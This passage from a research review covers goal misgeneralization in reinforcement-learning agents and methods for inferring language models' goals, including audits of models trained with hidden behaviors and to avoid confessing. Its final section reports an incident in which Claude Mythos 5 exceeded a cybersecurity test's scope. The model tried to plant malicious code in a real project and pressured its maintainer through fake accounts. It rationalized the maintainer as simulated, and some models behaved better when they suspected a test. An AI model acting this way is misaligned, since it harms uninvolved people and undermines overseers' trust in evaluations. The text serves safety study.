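| Goal moved; still goes to the usual place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralization, and the agent description fits much better than the device description. The last row shows a capability failure, and the device description fits only slightly better, probably because an agent that makes enough random errors also wanders.

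The researchers scripted all four behaviors in the grid rather than training networks, so the results show that the definition can sort cases whose answers are already known. They didn't apply the calculation to their trained agents. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, where choosing a useful prior over objectives is also hard.

### Keys, coins and the variety of training levels

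Langosco and colleagues proposed the trained agents' behavioral objectives themselves and checked whether each one fit the agents' behavior. They trained feedforward networks with PPO on modified games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically.

In one game, keys and chests, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. The researchers described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

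Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They concluded that the agent had learned to move right.

The number of coins an agent collects is weak evidence about its goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the same way. When the coin was placed at random, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on the way. Watching the trained agent was more informative. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The researchers then used their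 company's proprietary algorithm to compare unrewarded images from the new levels with images from training. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin reward as the correct one, an agent trained on it got the coin 71.70% of the time.

Varying the training levels also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent missed it much less often, and more randomization helped further. But a share this small may not be enough in other settings, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1 and that the proxy goal (moving right, say) leads to bad results in only a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average.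 Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, their theorem shows that it could stop at the agent with the wrong goal, though not that it will.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse moved around a maze containing cheese. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization persisted in two of the three games until about 10% of training levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy. In the third, 1% was enough. They also tested methods based on regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. In these methods, an adversary searches for levels with high regret and the agent trains on them. An agent that ignores cheese that has moved has high regret on those levels, so it trains on more of them. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within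 ε of the lowest possible, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels.

Existing methods only approximate this ideal. They generally did better than ordinary training, but in keys and chests one did worse because its estimates of the best possible score were unreliable. The approach also assumes that developers can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels.

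### The permeable wall

The CoinRun agent's behavior in ordinary test levels fits both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two by examining the network's value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. PPO trains this estimate together with the policy, which chooses actions. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it.

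The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the value estimate peaked just before the wall. If the agent had been heading for the place with the highest estimated value, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

Anyone who had read the agent's goal from its value estimate would therefore have predicted its behavior wrongly every time. But PPO uses the value estimate only during training, to judge how well the policy's actions turned out, and removing it afterwards wouldn't change the agent's behavior. A mesa-objective is different because, by definition, the system uses it to choose actions. The experiment is a good reason to check how an internal quantity affects actions before treating it as a goal, which Mikulik's argument for looking inside also requires. It isn't evidence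 that internal objectives in general fail to predict behavior.

The permeable-wall experiment also makes the behavioral objective more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. That description is accurate for ordinary levels, but the experiment suggests that the agent wasn't aiming for that location.

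None of these experiments shows whether the networks had learned to search. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work doesn't demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

### Wrong goal or missing ability

The CoinRun agent may not notice the coin it passes. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved performance, but agents whose requests were based on their internal state asked only after making mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the failure could be described as a wrong goal or as an inability to find coins.

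*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, defines goal misgeneralization more broadly than Langosco and colleagues do, since its definition applies to any learning system, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal, only behavior that an observer can view as performing some task well. But the system must also be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would teach it to achieve that goal much faster than training from scratch would. Whether a CoinRun agent with no representation of the coin meets this condition depends on how quickly it could learn to collect coins.

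Shah and colleagues' own main example is clearer. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and kept following it as penalties mounted, although it could observe its past rewards. It still moved skillfully around obstacles. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of capability.

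*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. In new layouts it got stuck, which the thesis calls goal misgeneralization. By Langosco and colleagues' criterion, this looks more like a capability failure, because an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal. The example still supports Mikulik's case for looking inside, because the weakness was visible in the tree before the tests confirmed it.

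### From guessed objectives to measured preferences

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward doesn't determine whether this is a mistake. It is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, so the mismatch is with the intended goal rather than the base objective.

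Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the obvious reading, that such agents are guided more by color than by shape, by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They noticed that the original game shrank its images in a way that hid lines about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Agents still preferred the gem when they corrected this. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

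Their explanation is that the network receives red, green and blue as separate channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green channels. An agent can learn to detect its goal through either one, and which one it learns to use is arbitrary. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, could change what an agent preferred. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two agents from the same training procedure can therefore have different behavioral objectives.

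Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, 12 with one goal throughout and 96 with one goal and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which it reached first. From these choices, they scored each object using the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. For 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, whereas they would be little use for predicting new pairs if its choices were incoherent.

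This method is closer to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) than the 2022 experiments, because the scores come from the agent's choices rather than a researcher's guess. It is still a narrow kind of IRL, since it can rank objects but cannot show that an agent's goal is simply to move right.

In these agents, shape generally mattered more than color, the opposite of the 2022 result. Preferences also depended on all of an agent's training. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal didn't share them. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version based only on the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model.

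Brown and Young used the same network design and training algorithm for all of these agents and trained each with only one random seed. Because there were so many agents, the general patterns are probably not due to chance. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an agent with the same training history and a different seed might rank the objects differently.

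## Studies of language models: goals inferred from choices and actions

Researchers seldom know whether a language model searches internally, so they usually infer its goals from its behavior, though most of their studies don't use the term "behavioral objective". A language model gets its task from a prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, so its apparent goal can change from one conversation to the next. One researcher may measure how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, while another may infer what it favors across thousands of prompts or what reward its developers trained it on.

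### Pursuing a goal set in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in an experiment similar to the earlier maze experiments. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square one move at a time, and showed it the whole grid as text. They judged how goal-directed the model was by how often its moves lay on a shortest route. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of moves did, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. The figure was 100% with no walls and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

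A low score in a hard maze could mean that the model pursues the goal weakly or that it navigates badly. Everitt, who had doubted the importance of the mesa-objective in 2019, worked with others on a 2025 measure that tries to separate these two explanations. According to Arghal and colleagues, the measure accounts for a model's abilities at the task and shows that goal-directedness and performance diverge in language models.

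Some of the grids contained a key, so the model can be compared with the agent that collected keys it couldn't use. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking that route adds no moves, so only the detours are evidence against the stated goal. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and that the prompt doesn't fully suppress this association. The model also reached the goal slightly less often when the key was there (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference could be chance.

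To find out why the model made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) before it began to reason. The best probes got about 70% of cells right and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore resemble the cleaning robot, whose false belief about dirt made its goal hard to recognize. But some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Changing the activations in single layers, at the positions the probes used, had no effect on the model's moves. It is therefore uncertain whether the model uses the reconstructed grid to choose its moves.

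### Utility functions fitted to choices

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between outcomes without specifying a goal in advance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred how 23 language models rank possible states of the world from their answers to forced-choice questions. Each question described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the pairs likely to be most informative. The researchers asked the model about each selected pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

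They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. Fitting consists of finding the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. The method is a close relative of the one Brown and Young used to score colored objects in mazes.

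A procedure like this will fit utilities to any set of answers, so the test is how well those utilities predict choices. They predicted the choices of larger models better. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them a quarter of the time. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

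Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values in a meaningful sense. The evidence for coherence is good, but it comes from answers about hypothetical situations, with nothing at stake. The method also averages out the effects of wording without showing that they are small. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time once the order was swapped, so it would appear indifferent between them. The fitted utility therefore describes a model's average answer and may not predict its choice under a particular wording. This concern is weaker for larger models, which were more consistent across versions of the same comparison, but a different request, such as one to act instead of stating a preference, could still produce a different ranking.

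The same caution applies to the paper's estimates of how GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, values lives in different countries. The researchers asked the model to compare outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each country. They calculated from the curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. Both the denial and the forced choices are behavior, and neither shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medical supplies.

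The researchers also trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations, and for larger models the probes did nearly as well as the fit itself. But as with the CoinRun agent's value estimate, finding a utility inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL itself to language models. They tried to recover the models' base objective from the text the models produced. Their models were small, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The experiment had three steps:

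1. **Train on a known reward.** The researchers used a toxicity classifier as the reward and trained each model with PPO to write less toxic text.
2. **Collect pairs of outputs.** For the same prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic one from the model before this training.
3. **Fit a reward to the pairs.** They represented the reward of an output o as R(o) = w·h(o) + b, where h(o) is the language model's internal representation of the text, and adjusted w and b so that the non-toxic output scored higher. Ranking a pair the wrong way round cost twice as much as ranking it correctly by the same distance gained.

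The researchers tested the recovered rewards by using them to sort toxic sentences from non-toxic ones. The smaller model's reward was right 84.15% of the time, and the larger model's was right 88.52% of the time. When the initial training had gone badly, the smaller model's reward was right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

These percentages measure agreement with toxicity labels, which isn't quite the same as recovering the original reward. Both recovered rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the classifier they were meant to reconstruct, whereas a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the classifier. The method also relied on pairs that already separated toxic from non-toxic text. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't have known to build those pairs without knowing that the training targeted toxicity.

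A more direct test is to train a fresh model on the recovered reward. Joselowitz and colleagues found that this reduced the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.38% to 6.15%, about the same as the 6.71% with the original reward. Both rewards made little difference to the larger model, whose probability fell from 23.65% to 22.29% with the recovered reward and to 22.16% with the original. A reward recovered after poor initial training raised the smaller model's probability of toxic output to 16.51%.

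Even in this simple setting, the reward was ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight of these candidates, which sorted sentences about equally well but assigned very different numbers. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, and others gave large bonuses for harmless text. The researchers consider this a strength, because each candidate might reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. But at least some of this variety is probably the harmless kind that Amin and Singh called representational, since adding a constant to every reward turns a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for harmless text.

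### Audits with a known answer

An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. To test how much an auditor can still discover, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI investigator try to identify each model's behavior. The behaviors included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some are closer to habits than to goals, so the audit tests something slightly broader than inferring an objective.

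To teach each behavior, the researchers trained some models on transcripts of conversations in which an assistant showed it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. The investigator, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

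With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits, but its success depended heavily on the behavior. It found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64, since deference may not show until well into a conversation. With conversations from Petri, a separate program that puts models through longer scenarios, it found the deference in 41 of 64 audits and the concern for animal welfare in 37.

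The most useful tools varied the input on a large scale. A helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them and returned the results to the investigator. The best version had the target continue plain text, outside the conversation format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The same technique without the helper model did not improve it. These results fit Amin and Singh's theory, in which an observer learns more by watching an agent in more environments.

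However, most of the gain came from models trained on documents. Among these, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models with the weaker training against confession. But when a document-trained model continues plain text, it may simply reproduce training documents that describe it, so the goal is leaked rather than inferred from behavior. Models trained on transcripts are a better test of behavioral evidence. On these models, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession.

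Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator tools for examining a model's activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they hardly changed it on transcript-trained models. One tool, which pushed a model's activations toward honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. These results seem to weaken Mikulik's argument that it helps to look inside a model, though a more capable investigator might have gained more from the same tools. The investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied, because it rarely called the tool, mistook the evidence for noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis.

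The success of behavioral audits also depends on how much a model reveals in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models trained to have a racial, gender or age bias in clinical questions. The more often a model's reasoning openly relied on its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's internals found the bias (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who relies on that reasoning will do worse with a model that acts on a bias without mentioning it.

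### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took part in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

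The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, so a false belief might explain why it attacked them. If so, correcting the belief should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different facts.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so a summary periodically replaces the earlier record. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and replaced words that misleadingly suggested a simulation. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. In some replays, they let the model continue while another AI system invented the responses to its actions, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly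 about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued in every replay, even with all 16. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. Adding a section that told the model not to attack had far more effect on its actions, though it still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

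This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the false-belief explanation. The model could use the facts to answer a question correctly, but they didn't change its actions. An explicit prohibition usually did, which suggests that the model was pursuing the task with some regard for orders and little for the people affected. But the model might also reach a different conclusion about the maintainer while working than it does when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

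They think that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task influences how it weighs the evidence. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the clearly invalid reasons were for calling the maintainer simulated. This is partly expected, because the maintainer was real and there were good arguments for saying so. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task, without evidence to support the change.

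Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. So a model's answer to one question is an unreliable measure of what it "knows" while acting.

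Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
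| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last two models never attempted a delivery, so a count of completed attacks can't distinguish them. If their stated reasons are accurate, they would behave differently once an attack became easier. But the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify those reasons.

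The results are also harder to interpret when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as fake. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the responses to its actions as fabricated, so its 32% result may not show what it would do on the real internet. But the attacks went beyond its instructions, and Mythos 5 had mistakenly described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation.

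A model can also look better than it is because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the scenario might be a test of its alignment. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked far less. They may have become safer or better at recognizing this kind of test, as the deceptive agent on the 3×3 grid recognized its training episodes. The researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed to the drop in attacks.
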